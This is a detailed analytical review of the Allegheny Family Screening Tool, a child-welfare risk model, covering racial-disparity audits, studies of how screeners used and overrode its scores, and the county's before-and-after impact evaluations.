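A larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero, which makes the model simpler. According to the audit, the developers chose the largest λ that kept AUC within one standard error of the best result. Since they accepted a small loss of accuracy for simplicity, it is fair to ask whether they should accept a similar loss to reduce disparity.

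Removing juvenile probation records lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.739 to 0.737. Given 1,000 pairs of children, each with one child later removed from their home and one not, the model without those records would put two more pairs in the wrong order. The developers' 95% confidence interval for Version 2's AUC ran from 0.748 to 0.771, about ten times as wide as that difference. A loss of 0.002 could still be real, because two models tested on the same children share much of the same random error, but it seems unlikely to matter much.

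These records also differ widely by race. Black alleged victims were almost three times as likely as white ones to be, or to have been, on juvenile probation. In the ACLU's summary of the audit, Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues cite a study of the county in which Black girls were ten times as likely as white girls to enter the juvenile justice system, and Black boys seven times as likely as white boys. If policing explains part of that difference, the model treats the results of policing as risk at home. Without the probation data, the share of households with a probation history that the tool labels high risk would have fallen by more than 10%. Since 69% of those households are Black, Black families would probably have benefited most.

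The county wanted screeners to "make decisions based on as much information as possible", a goal the auditors quote from a 2018 evaluation. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services justifies this goal in its 2024 review by saying that manual risk checklists may leave out relevant factors because they have to be short enough for workers to complete quickly. Yet one of the review's main examples is a California model built only from child protection records. Of the 7% of children whom that model ranked as highest risk, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group picked by a manual tool. This comparison supports using a statistical model, but it isn't evidence for adding jail, probation or health records.

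### Behavioral health records

Behavioral health records raise a question about disability as well as race, because the Americans with Disabilities Act can cover some of the conditions in them. The US Justice Department has reportedly looked into the disability question. Three variables from these records affected scores in the model that the auditors studied: whether the alleged victim had any behavioral health history, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and the number of days since a parent with such a history last used the services.

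The auditors looked for people whose records matched on every input except the alleged perpetrator's behavioral health flag. They found several, both in the old records and in the live data from 2021. Those with the flag scored 0 to 3 points higher.

The flag has the same weight for everyone, but its effect on the score varies. It adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of removal, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), while each score covers a fixed share of children rather than a fixed range of probabilities. Where many children have similar probabilities, each score covers a narrow range, so a small increase in log-odds can raise the score by several points. At the top the ranges are wide, and the same increase may not change the score. An increase of three points can still be decisive, because it can move a household from 15, which is shown as a number on a colored bar, to 18, where investigation is the default.

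Matched cases like these are strong evidence about how the model works. They can't show that the model overstates the risk in these families, since a parent's mental illness or addiction might really make removal more likely. But the records come from public agencies, so a parent who gets treatment for depression through a public program may have a flag, while a parent with the same condition and a private therapist probably won't. The variable therefore partly measures who uses public services, as well as who is ill.

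Retraining the model without behavioral health data also produced a very similar AUC, so the data seem to add little predictive value, but these were only the variables left after the cuts made for Version 2. Vaithianathan and colleagues planned to restore the dropped fields in a new form, and the auditors reported that the model in use when they wrote included diagnoses. The score differences the auditors measured may therefore understate or overstate those in the later model.

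### Records that never expire

Some variables, which the auditors call "ever-in" variables, record whether a person has ever been in a county system, however long ago. A jail stay counts even if the charge never led to a conviction, and enrolling in Medicaid counts as public benefits even if the person never used it.

| Ever in | Black households | Non-Black households | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
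| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% | 3.0 |
| County jail | 65% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Any public benefits program | 97% | 80% | 1.2 |

The ratio for public benefits looks small because most households in both groups have the flag. Only 3% of Black households lack it, compared with 20% of non-Black households.

These percentages describe the households in the data, and the model did not necessarily use every flag. Vaithianathan and colleagues removed public benefits records from Version 2, so the last row is more relevant to Version 1. Their list of weighted variables includes the permanent jail flag only for the alleged perpetrator and the child being scored, so a parent's old jail stay would count through that flag only if the call named the parent as the alleged perpetrator. The July 2021 weights differed slightly, but the auditors' claim that a parent who was ever in jail is "forever seen as riskier"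 is probably too broad for Version 2.

Responding to an Associated Press article, Child Welfare Monitor rejects this whole line of criticism, arguing that a factor can bear on a child's safety whether or not the parents can control it. This is correct as a point about prediction, since a parent's history may be informative even though it can't change. But when the auditors retrained the model without the ever-in variables, AUC again fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the permanent flags added almost no predictive information beyond the other variables.

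The effect on the racial gap was modest too. Among referrals that named five or more people, the original model recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black households, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the ever-in variables, the gap was 15.6 points, about nine-tenths as large.

Both results probably occur because Version 2's other variables carry much of the same information as the permanent flags. These variables include months in jail over the past one to three years, recent months on probation, and earlier referrals. A model without the flags can therefore still give most families similar scores. However, removing the flags lets a family's record improve with time. The auditors emphasize this because families often don't know that the tool exists and have little chance to correct or contest the data it uses.

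### How good are the alternatives?

AUC fell by less than 0.01 even when the auditors removed the juvenile probation, behavioral health and ever-in variables together. This is good evidence that the developers could have left these variables out, but weaker evidence that doing so would have had no drawbacks. AUC measures performance across the whole range of scores, while the county's default rule uses a cutoff at a score of 18.

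Vaithianathan and colleagues made the same point when they compared methods for Version 2. They called performance under the protocols the more important measure for the county, and their results show how much AUC can miss.

| Method | AUC | Referrals flagged | Share of referrals with a removal that were flagged | Black share of flagged children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 23% | 39% | 28% |
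| LASSO (chosen) | 0.76 | 24% | 54% | 37% |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 25% | 57% | 36% |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 26% | 57% | 35% |

The last three methods have almost the same AUC, but XGBoost would have caught nearly four percentage points more of the referrals that led to a removal than LASSO would. It would have done this partly by flagging more families, so the lower share of Black children among those it flagged doesn't mean it would have flagged fewer Black children. Plain logistic regression would have flagged a much smaller share of Black children, but it would also have missed many more removals. An agency could reasonably reject that alternative, but it would find it much harder to justify keeping the juvenile probation data on grounds of accuracy.

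A complete test of an alternative design would hold the number of flagged referrals constant, then compare how many removals each design catches and the racial gap at the cutoff. The test would still rely on removal as the measure of harm. If removal decisions are biased, a less biased model could look less accurate because it predicts those decisions less well.

### Predicted flags and real decisions

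The 33% and 20% figures estimate what the tool would have recommended for calls made before it existed. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the design "could have" created inequitable outcomes. HRDAG is less careful on its web page, where the title says that data analysis "confirmed" bias and the text lists race among the factors in the score, although the county leaves race out.

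The audit also did not measure what staff did with the scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues call a different study of the tool "purely theoretical" because it was based on hypothetical screening with no human input, and the same objection applies to the audit. The objection is weaker for the high-risk protocol, since staff usually follow that default.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services maintains, based on studies of actual decisions, that the tool is "reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". The county is comparing the tool with screeners who worked without it, while the auditors compared it with other versions of the tool. Both could be right, since the tool may have narrowed the old gap and a different design might have narrowed it further.

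The auditors and the county have barely engaged with each other in print. The auditors asked the county for comment on January 23 and February 22, 2023, and had received none when they published. The county's review appeared about a year later and cites critical interviews with parents and screeners, but its reference list does not include the audit.

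## Studies of how call screeners used the score

Under the first version of the tool, staff closed about four in ten of the referrals that it marked for "mandatory" investigation. Their choice of which families to let go affects the racial gap in investigations as much as the score does. The ACLU auditors estimated that the tool labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households high-risk, a gap of 13 points. If staff closed 40% of the flagged referrals in both groups, 20% of Black households and 12% of non-Black households would be investigated, and the gap would shrink to 8 points. If staff closed 40% of the flagged referrals for non-Black households and none for Black households, the gap would grow to 21 points. Staff also investigate many families that the tool didn't flag, which changes the gap too.

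### When the screen showed the wrong score

Some of the best evidence on how staff used the score comes from a software fault. Until December 2017, when a screener ran the tool, some lookups of the family's records wrongly returned zero, so a family with three earlier referrals could be scored as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close to it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those that screeners saw. The data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those without a score, those the county was legally required to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. An ethics board would probably not let researchers deliberately show screeners false scores about children who might be in danger. The fault produced false scores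 by accident, so the study works as a natural experiment.

Screeners did not simply follow the displayed score. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Had they relied on the display alone, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. They also investigated 57% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases marked as mandatory. Since the 66% includes the mistaken flags, the rate for correct flags must have been higher.

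Even so, 57% of mistaken flags led to an investigation, well above the overall rate of about 45%. Staff showed little sign of noticing when scores below the top of the scale were too high.

The other comparison holds the correct score constant to isolate the effect of the display. For families who should have had the mandatory flag, the display seems to have made little difference. Staff investigated about the same share of them whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

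That result is hard to reconcile with what happened at launch, when the investigation rate for families who met the mandatory standard rose from 58% to 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attributed the rise to the tool because they saw no other change in policy or in the calls. But *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a process evaluation by Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm the county hired, describes other changes that came with the tool. Screeners had previously gathered information for supervisors, who made the decision. Now screeners also had to rate each family's risk and safety and recommend a decision. Some of the rise may have come from this new procedure rather than from the score.

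Screeners could catch the errors because they had the caller's account and could open the underlying records. A screener who had just read about three earlier referrals had reason to doubt a low score. But if the records were biased, or the model gave them too much weight, they would give a screener no reason to doubt the score. The study is therefore good evidence for giving staff access to the raw records, but weak evidence that staff can correct racial bias in them. Many of these screeners had also learned the job without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues did, so screeners may catch fewer errors as experienced staff leave.

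Another weakness of the natural experiment is that the recalculated score used later records, which might, for example, name a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation turned up new information that raised the recalculated score, the screener would appear to have spotted an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes mattered much less than the false zeros.

The study found no significant change in racial disparities after the tool's launch. Among families who met the mandatory standard, investigation rates rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. The study did not report whether staff caught wrong scores equally often for Black and white families, which is the comparison a disparate impact audit would most need.

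### Staff decisions compared with the score alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions on GPS referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 with what would have happened if staff had always followed the score. In this hypothetical, staff investigate every referral with a score of 15 or more, which is where the high band on the display begins, and close the rest. The comparison uses the recalculated scores, which are the ones the tool should have shown.

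In April 2022, shortly before the team presented the paper at a conference, county staff advised them to use different data because the identifiers for individual children contained errors and the county had a better way to mark families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses on the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The correction cut the number of child records from after the tool's launch from 51,750 to 35,697.

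| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| "Mandatory" flag alone | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 | 1.56 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |

The main finding still held. Following the score alone would have produced a gap 10.8 points wider than the gap staff produced, compared with 11 points in the original paper.

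The rerun did not reproduce the finding on accuracy. The team counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was reported again within two months, and a decision to close as correct if neither happened. In the original paper, the score alone was right 51.0% of the time and staff 46.5%. In the rerun, the score was right 48.4% of the time and staff 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The measure was questionable in both analyses because of selective labels, since the team judged hypothetical decisions by what happened after the real ones.

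The rerun also removed an apparent rise of about 10 points in the overall investigation rate after the launch. In the rerun, the racial gap fell by 0.7 points after the launch, compared with 2.3 points in the original analysis.

The 10.8-point difference depends partly on the cutoff. The team chose 15 in part because the rule would then select about as many children for investigation as staff did. In the corrected data, however, the rule would select about 59% of the Black and white children, while staff selected about 47%. But the cutoff doesn't explain the whole difference. The mandatory flag covers only about 27% of these children, yet its gap is still wider than staff's. In the original data, the score alone had a wider gap than staff at every cutoff from 10 to 20.

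#### Was the comparison fair to the tool?

From the start, the county intended the tool to support call screeners' decisions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote in 2024 that screeners "always maintain the discretion" to treat the score as one part of a wider judgment.

The comparison is therefore a poor forecast of what Allegheny would do, but it isolates the score's contribution, which staff decisions can hide. An agency that sees only the 7-point gap can't tell whether its staff are offsetting a skewed score. If they are, the gap could widen when the agency makes its default rules stricter or hires people who defer to the score. Allegheny extended its defaults in 2018, when it added the low-risk protocol.

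The comparison doesn't show that staff corrected the tool, although the paper's title suggests it. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post from a University of Minnesota research lab, goes further by calling workers "responsible for reducing racial disparities in the AFST". But the gap in staff decisions was only 7.8 points before they had any score to correct. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have largely kept deciding as they had before. Staff can't have ignored the score completely, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions matched it more closely after the launch. The tool may have changed which families staff investigated within each racial group but had little effect on the gap between the groups, which would be consistent with both studies.

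Cheng and colleagues also did not separate warranted from unwarranted disparity, so their study does not show whether the narrower gap was fairer. If the Black children with high scores really were in more danger, some of the decisions that narrowed the gap left endangered children without a visit.

### Why staff disagreed with the score

In July 2021 researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the county's intake office. They watched screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool. Cheng and colleagues and *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) both drew on these visits, so their findings don't independently confirm each other. By then the county had replaced the model behind the 2016–18 figures, so the interviews can only suggest reasons for the earlier pattern.

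Staff said they based their decisions mainly on the details of the allegation and the circumstances around it. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody after a juvenile probation hearing. The screener wanted to close the referral because investigating the home would serve no purpose. In another case, a caller said that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The low-risk protocol called for closing the referral, but the screener planned to override it because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before. Staff also discounted high scores they attributed to parents in custody disputes repeatedly reporting each other.

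Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies and too low if they had little. Black families in the county tend to have more such contact, so a screener who adjusted for it would narrow the racial gap even without thinking about race. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

Five screeners said they considered whether racial bias had affected a report or the county's data. Doing so could correct a real distortion, but a screener who discounts reports only when the family is Black risks a claim of disparate treatment. Cheng and colleagues note that nondiscrimination law may make staff reluctant to admit that they consider race. An auditor should therefore be cautious about interview answers about race.

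### What staff knew about the model

In early 2017, 17 of the 18 screeners who answered a survey by Hornby Zeller Associates said they understood what the score predicted. Half were confident that it predicted this accurately. Fifteen had at least occasionally seen a score that looked wrong given the family's history. Some of them were probably right, because the county had fixed two problems with client identification numbers in November 2016 but the fault with the false zeros remained. About half the respondents said they told a supervisor when a score looked wrong. Collecting and checking those complaints might have revealed the fault sooner.

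Kawakami and colleagues found that most staff knew very little about how the model produced the score, even after years of using it. The county publishes detailed documentation but told staff little, so that they could not adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

Staff tried to work out how the tool calculated scores. They made a game of guessing scores, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses were correct, including that earlier referrals and younger children raise the score. But some staff still believed that receiving public benefits raised it, though the county had dropped those records in 2018, and some wrongly thought the type of allegation made no difference.

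Staff believed that larger families score higher. The model gives the number of children a negative weight, but staff see only the highest score of any child in the household, which tends to be higher when there are more children. Their belief could therefore be correct for the displayed score, even though it is wrong about how the model weights family size.

Withholding information about the tool from staff did not entirely prevent manipulation. One participant avoided entering too many allegation types for fear of raising the score unfairly. If such caution varies with the family's race, it will skew the scores before anyone overrides them, and an audit of overrides alone will not detect it.

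Staff were also unreliable judges of the tool's influence on them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. While the researchers watched, the same screener switched from closing a referral to investigating it after seeing a high score, though the score was not high enough to trigger the default. The 2017 survey may also understate the tool's influence. Five of the 18 screeners said they rarely or never used it to inform recommendations on referrals without the mandatory flag.

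### How staff read the high-risk default

Several staff members felt less free to override the high-risk protocol than the written rule suggests. They described monthly meetings at which county analysts discussed how often staff overrode it. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but they sensed that in some months they had gone over it. A supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure most high-risk referrals went to investigation.

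Some staff therefore sent families to investigation against their own judgment. Others accepted the default to avoid the tedium of writing an explanation. The explanations were also meant to give the county feedback on scores that might be wrong, but staff said they often heard nothing back or got a reply explaining why the score was correct. Some had stopped giving feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had.

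This complicates Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's finding that staff followed the high-risk default more often after October 2019 than under Version 1. The increase could mean that the model and the rules had improved, that staff trusted them more, or that staff had learned not to object. Thirteen interviews can't establish which explanation matters most, but they show that frequent agreement doesn't prove the score is good.

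### What an agency should log

Even the override rate is uncertain. For Version 1, staff closed 21% of "mandatory" cases in Cheng and colleagues' original data, 34% in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study and 39% in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's. The studies covered different periods, excluded different referrals and did not all use the scores that staff had seen. An agency that wants to repeat this work should record the following for every referral, as it happens.

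| Record | What an auditor can test with it |
|---|---|
| Score and default shown, with the time, the inputs and the model version | Whether staff follow wrong scores, and for which families |
| Screener's recommendation, before and after seeing the score | Whether the score changes decisions |
| Any override, its direction and who made it | Whether staff override more often for one racial group |
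| Reason for the override | Whether staff accept the same reason for every group |
| Final decision | The racial gap that families actually experience |

Agencies must store each score exactly as it appeared on the screen. If Allegheny had kept only corrected scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues could not have studied how screeners responded to the wrong ones. Agencies should also log every run of the tool, because staff sometimes run it several times with different inputs.

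Accounts differ on when screeners used the score. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners making a recommendation and then running the tool, while Kawakami and colleagues describe them using the score to reach one. One staff member asked Hornby Zeller Associates for a way to change the risk and safety ratings after seeing the score, which suggests that the software locked them at that point. An auditor would want to keep that lock and also have screeners record a recommendation before seeing the score, which they couldn't change afterward. Comparing it with the recommendation they made after seeing the score would show in which cases the score changed a screener's mind.

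The agency needs to record recommendations for all referrals, not just those with an override. A screener who closes a referral with a score of 16 has disagreed with the tool without overriding it, because no default applies at that score. A short list of reason categories with room for a comment would be easier to count than Allegheny's free-text explanations. The agency must also be able to link each entry to the right child and to that child's recorded race. The 2022 rerun showed how much bad identifiers and exclusions can change the results.

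The agency can also use the same log to monitor staff, and staff who expect this may stop overriding scores they believe are wrong. The agency could reduce this risk by showing auditors the individual entries and managers only the totals, and by responding to the reasons staff write down.

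## The county's commissioned before-and-after evaluations

The county hired two Stanford University researchers to find out whether staff decisions improved after the tool's launch, which studies of how staff used the score cannot show. It decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The researchers instead compared decisions made before and after the launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2019 report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, covers the first version of the tool, and their 2023 report covers the model and rules in use from late October 2019.

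### How the first evaluation worked

The 2019 evaluation compared about 31,000 children from GPS referrals between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 from referrals between December 2016 and May 2018. It left out the tool's first four months, when the software gave no score unless it recognized a child on the referral. Many babies have no county record, even if their parents have long ones.

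Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision to close a referral as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. For example, if staff investigate 100 children, open cases for 40 and receive new reports about five of the other 60, the accuracy of their investigations is 45%.

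Investigators did not see the score, so they could not simply confirm it. But a new report counts as evidence that a decision to investigate was right, or that a decision to close a referral was wrong. If teachers and neighbors report Black families more readily than white families, decisions to investigate Black children will look more accurate than they are, and decisions to close their referrals will look less accurate than they are. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged this problem for closed referrals.

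A simple comparison of averages can mislead if a rate was already rising or falling before the launch. The evaluators therefore also used an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the monthly rates before a change and another to the rates after it. In simplified form,

monthly rate = *a* + *b* × (months since the data begin) + *c* × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + *d* × (months since the launch).

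Here *b* is the slope before the launch, *c* is the jump at the launch, and *d* is the change in slope afterward. The full model has a similar pair of terms for a Pennsylvania law that took effect at the end of 2014 and increased the number of reports.

The jump and the change in slope measure the tool's effect only if nothing else changed abruptly at the same time, but other things did change in Allegheny. For example, staff had previously needed to visit any home with a child under 7 before closing a referral, a step called field screening. The county lowered that age to under 4 when it introduced the tool.

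### Results for the first version

The accuracy of investigations rose by about 10 percentage points when the tool launched, then fell by about half a point a month, which reversed part of the gain. The table shows average rates for each period, adjusted for changes in the families referred.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of investigations | 43.0% | 49.5% | 45.5% | 45.4% |
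| Accuracy of closed referrals | 82.7% | 81.6% | 85.3% | 83.4% |
| Children screened in | 48.6% | 46.8% | 50.0% | 46.0% |

For Black children, accuracy rose by 8 points at first, but the gain faded faster and the average didn't change. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated that the tool and the new policies led to 24 more accurate investigations a month, about 20 of them involving white children and none involving Black children. The small drop in the accuracy of closed referrals was not statistically significant overall. It was largest among children aged 4 to 6, the group affected by the change in field screening.

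In its summary, the county said the tool had reduced racial disparities in case openings, partly because staff opened cases for more white children. The evaluators were more reserved and found "no large or consistent differences" between racial groups. After the launch, investigations of Black children were 4 percentage points less likely to count as accurate than investigations of white children, which may mean that staff were investigating Black families on weaker grounds.

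#### The investigation rate

Before the tool launched, the share of children whom staff screened in was falling by 0.45 percentage points a month. Afterward it was flat. The change was most noticeable for Black children, whose rate had been falling by 0.67 percentage points a month, compared with 0.22 for white children.

Whether the tool increased or decreased investigations of Black families depends on what would have happened without it. If the earlier trends had continued, staff would have investigated far fewer Black children than they did, so by this standard the tool widened the racial gap. But on average, staff investigated Black children less often after the launch than before it, and the unadjusted gap narrowed from 9.4 percentage points to 7.4.

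Extending the earlier trends soon produces strange results, with the investigation rate for Black children falling to about a third by May 2018, below the rate for white children. The rate for Black children had begun to fall when the new law brought in more reports, and such a decline would probably have slowed even without the tool. The averages therefore seem the better guide, although they can't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes either.

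#### Consistency among screeners

The county also hoped that screeners who saw the same scores would make more similar decisions. Eleven screeners had handled at least 350 referrals in each period. The differences among them did not change significantly, either overall or by the child's race, but a test of 11 people could have detected only a very large change.

There was a bigger difference between these 11 screeners and the others. The 11 screened in 48% of children before the launch and 53% after it, while the others' rate fell from 48% to 36%. These figures don't adjust for differences in the calls each group took. Still, a family's chance of an investigation may have come to depend more on which screener took the call, and the consistency test could not have detected this.

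### The second evaluation

The 2023 evaluation compared 23,555 children from January 2015 to July 2016 with 16,010 from October 2019 onward. It counted children once for each episode, for totals of 31,379 and 20,114. The evaluators followed each case for 180 days, which let them study removals.

This time the evaluators used regressions, rather than an interrupted time series, to estimate how often each outcome would have occurred if the same mix of children had been referred in both periods. They also used the later model to score the earlier referrals. For removals and new reports, they used survival models, which account for how long each event took to happen.

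Overall, the adjusted screen-in rate rose by about 2 points. The next table gives the adjusted results by race for GPS referrals.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after | Racial gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 44.1% | 47.1% | 49.1% | 50.5% | 5.0 to 3.4 |
| Case opened after investigation | 37.1% | 31.7% | 42.7% | 32.1% | 5.6 to 0.4 |
| Removed within 180 days of a screen-in | 7.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 5.0% | 1.4 to −0.9 |
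| Reported again within 180 days of a screen-out | 28.1% | 25.4% | 27.0% | 26.4% | −1.1 to 1.0 |

The change in the screen-in gap was not statistically significant, but the other three changes were. New reports after a closed referral fell less for Black children than for white children (last row). Removals after a closed referral also fell, from 2.5% to 1.0% before adjustment, so there is little sign that staff were closing more referrals about children in danger.

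The clearest evidence that the tool affected racial gaps in investigations comes from the highest scores. Before the launch, staff investigated 59% of Black children and 52% of white children in the group that the high-risk protocol would later cover. After October 2019, they investigated 78% of both. At medium and high scores outside the protocol, the gaps grew slightly, though not significantly. A pandemic or a general change in attitudes would probably not have closed the gap for the high-risk group and left it open in the middle of the scale. The protocol's default rule probably made staff treat Black and white families with top scores more alike.

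#### The gap before adjustment

Without adjustment, the racial gap in screening doubled from 6.7 percentage points to 13.5. Staff screened in 49.0% of Black children and 42.2% of white children in the earlier period, compared with 56.6% and 43.2% in the later one.

This is consistent with the adjusted result. The adjusted figures compare Black and white children as if both groups had the same mix of scores, ages and case histories. Adjusting this way is a sensible check on whether staff treat similar families alike, but it removes any gap that arises because Black families get higher scores. Once a rule sends most top-scoring families to investigation, a group with more top scores will face more investigations, even if staff apply the rule evenly.

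The tool may not be the only cause of the wider gap. Until September 2017, staff usually closed new reports about families who already had an open case or investigation, but from July 2019 they usually investigated those reports. If Black families were more likely to have an open case or investigation, the policy change would have widened the gap by itself. The later referrals also involved more high-risk children of all races.

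An agency that runs a disparate impact check should publish both the unadjusted and the adjusted gap between groups. The unadjusted gap shows how the burden of investigations falls on each group, and the adjusted gap helps explain the difference. An agency that reports only the gap adjusted for its own risk score assumes that the score is fair, which is one of the things the check is meant to test.

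### How much of the change came from the tool?

The fall in removals looks like good news, especially for Black families, but the tool may not have caused it. Removals also fell after CPS referrals, which the county must investigate regardless of the score.

| Removed within 180 days, adjusted | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a GPS screen-in | 8.0% | 5.3% | −2.7 | −33% |
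| After a CPS referral | 4.4% | 2.9% | −1.5 | −33% |

The removal rate fell by 1.2 percentage points more after GPS referrals than after CPS referrals, and the tool might have caused that difference. But both rates fell by a third, so there is no relative difference to attribute to the tool. Both rates might well have fallen by the same proportion if the agency and the courts had simply become more reluctant to remove children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that other changes in policy and practice may have caused at least part of the fall. They also warned against simply subtracting the CPS change from the GPS change, because the tool might have indirectly influenced later decisions in CPS cases.

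The evidence on racial gaps is somewhat better. The gap in case openings after GPS investigations almost disappeared, while the gap after CPS referrals narrowed only from about 4 points to 3.4. For removals, the report omits the most useful comparison, adjusted CPS figures by race. In its unadjusted figures, the removal gap fell from 2.9 points to 2.2 for CPS referrals and from 2.1 to −0.2 for GPS screen-ins. That pattern favors the tool, but the evaluators did not test the difference.

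More than three years separate the two periods, and the county changed several rules in between. In March 2019, for example, it switched from automatically opening a case when an investigation reached its 60th day to automatically not opening one. The evaluators excluded investigations that lasted 60 days or more, but the new rule may also have changed how staff handled those approaching the deadline.

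COVID-19 is a harder problem because the evaluators studied referrals up to early October 2020, and more than half of the later period fell after mid-March, when the pandemic began to disrupt schools, jobs and social services. They adjusted for the pandemic months but assumed that the pandemic affected Black and white families in the same way. If it didn't, their estimate of the effect of the tool and its policies would include the difference. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince doubted that their adjustments captured the pandemic's full effects.

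They argued that the combined effect of the tool and the surrounding policies may matter most, since agencies usually change other things when they introduce such a tool. Measuring the combined effect makes sense for Allegheny, which has to decide whether to keep the whole package. It is less helpful to an agency that wants to adopt a similar model with different rules. Such an agency could learn more by showing scores for a random half of referrals at first, or by starting in one office and changing nothing else for several months.

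### "Modestly narrowed" or "100% of gap eliminated"

The 2023 report concluded that the tool and the accompanying changes had "modestly narrowed" racial differences in several outcomes. Six months later, Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* presented the same results as percentages of the original gap.

| Outcome for GPS referrals | Share of gap eliminated, according to the county | Marked as statistically significant? |
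|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 32% | No |
| Case opened | 92% | Yes |
| Removal within six months | 100% | No |

The county's table also lists five results from two other studies, a 2023 paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues and a randomized trial in Colorado, and marks all five as significant. The county called the agreement among the three studies "striking". Two of the three Stanford figures lack the asterisk that marks significance, which a reader could easily miss.

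The county's table does not mark the change in the removal gap as statistically significant. That may be too cautious, because the evaluators' 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 0.7 to 3.9 points and excludes zero. The table's figure of 100% is also questionable. The gap was only 1.4 points to begin with, and it reversed, leaving white children with a removal rate 0.9 points higher than that of Black children. The reversed gap was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove there was no gap. The county is more careful in its text, where it reports only "suggestive evidence" that the gap had gone.

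The 100% figure also covers only children whom staff investigated. Staff still investigate Black children more often, so equal removal rates after an investigation would mean unequal rates among all children reported. Combining the report's unadjusted figures for screened-in and screened-out GPS referrals gives the rates for all GPS referrals.

| Removed within 180 days of any GPS referral, unadjusted | Before | After |
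|---|---|---|
| Black children | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| White children | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Racial gap in points | 2.1 | 1.2 |

By this measure, a little over half of the gap remained. The fall is still substantial, and removals became less common in both groups.

The summary also makes the tool's contribution look clearer than it was, because it compares an adjusted result for GPS referrals with an unadjusted test for CPS referrals. Allegheny County said that the fall in removals after CPS referrals was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.801). That *p*-value comes from the report's unadjusted figures, in which CPS removals rose slightly, from 4.2% to 4.3%. The adjusted estimate was a fall of a third, with a confidence interval that only just reaches zero.

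### Drawing in more white families

A racial gap can narrow without any benefit to Black families. Suppose staff investigate 50% of Black families and 40% of white families. The gap would disappear if the Black rate fell to 40%, but also if the white rate rose to 50%. In the second case, staff would investigate Black families as often as before and white families more often. Critics can reasonably object to calling this a reduction in harm.

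The objection fits some of the Stanford results. In the second evaluation, the adjusted screen-in rate rose by 3.0 points for white children and 1.4 points for Black children, which narrowed the gap. In the first evaluation, the county attributed the smaller disparity partly to an increase in cases opened for white children.

It does not fit the later results on case openings and removals, which fell for both groups, and fell more for Black children. It is unclear how much the tool contributed to these declines.

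Defenders of the tool can also reply that drawing in more white families is an improvement if staff had been overlooking white children who needed help. The first evaluation gives this some support. After the launch, staff investigated a slightly smaller share of white children, but those investigations led to further action or a new report more often. The tool seems to have helped staff choose different white families, not simply more of them. But the calibration gap that Chouldechova and colleagues found suggests that the default rule also drew in some white families at lower risk.

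Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince noted that a narrower gap between groups' investigation rates isn't necessarily fairer, since staff could be missing more endangered children in one group. An agency should therefore publish each group's rates before and after the launch, not just the gap. It should also publish what investigators found and what happened to the children whose referrals staff closed.

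## A study of whether racial gaps narrowed after the tool arrived

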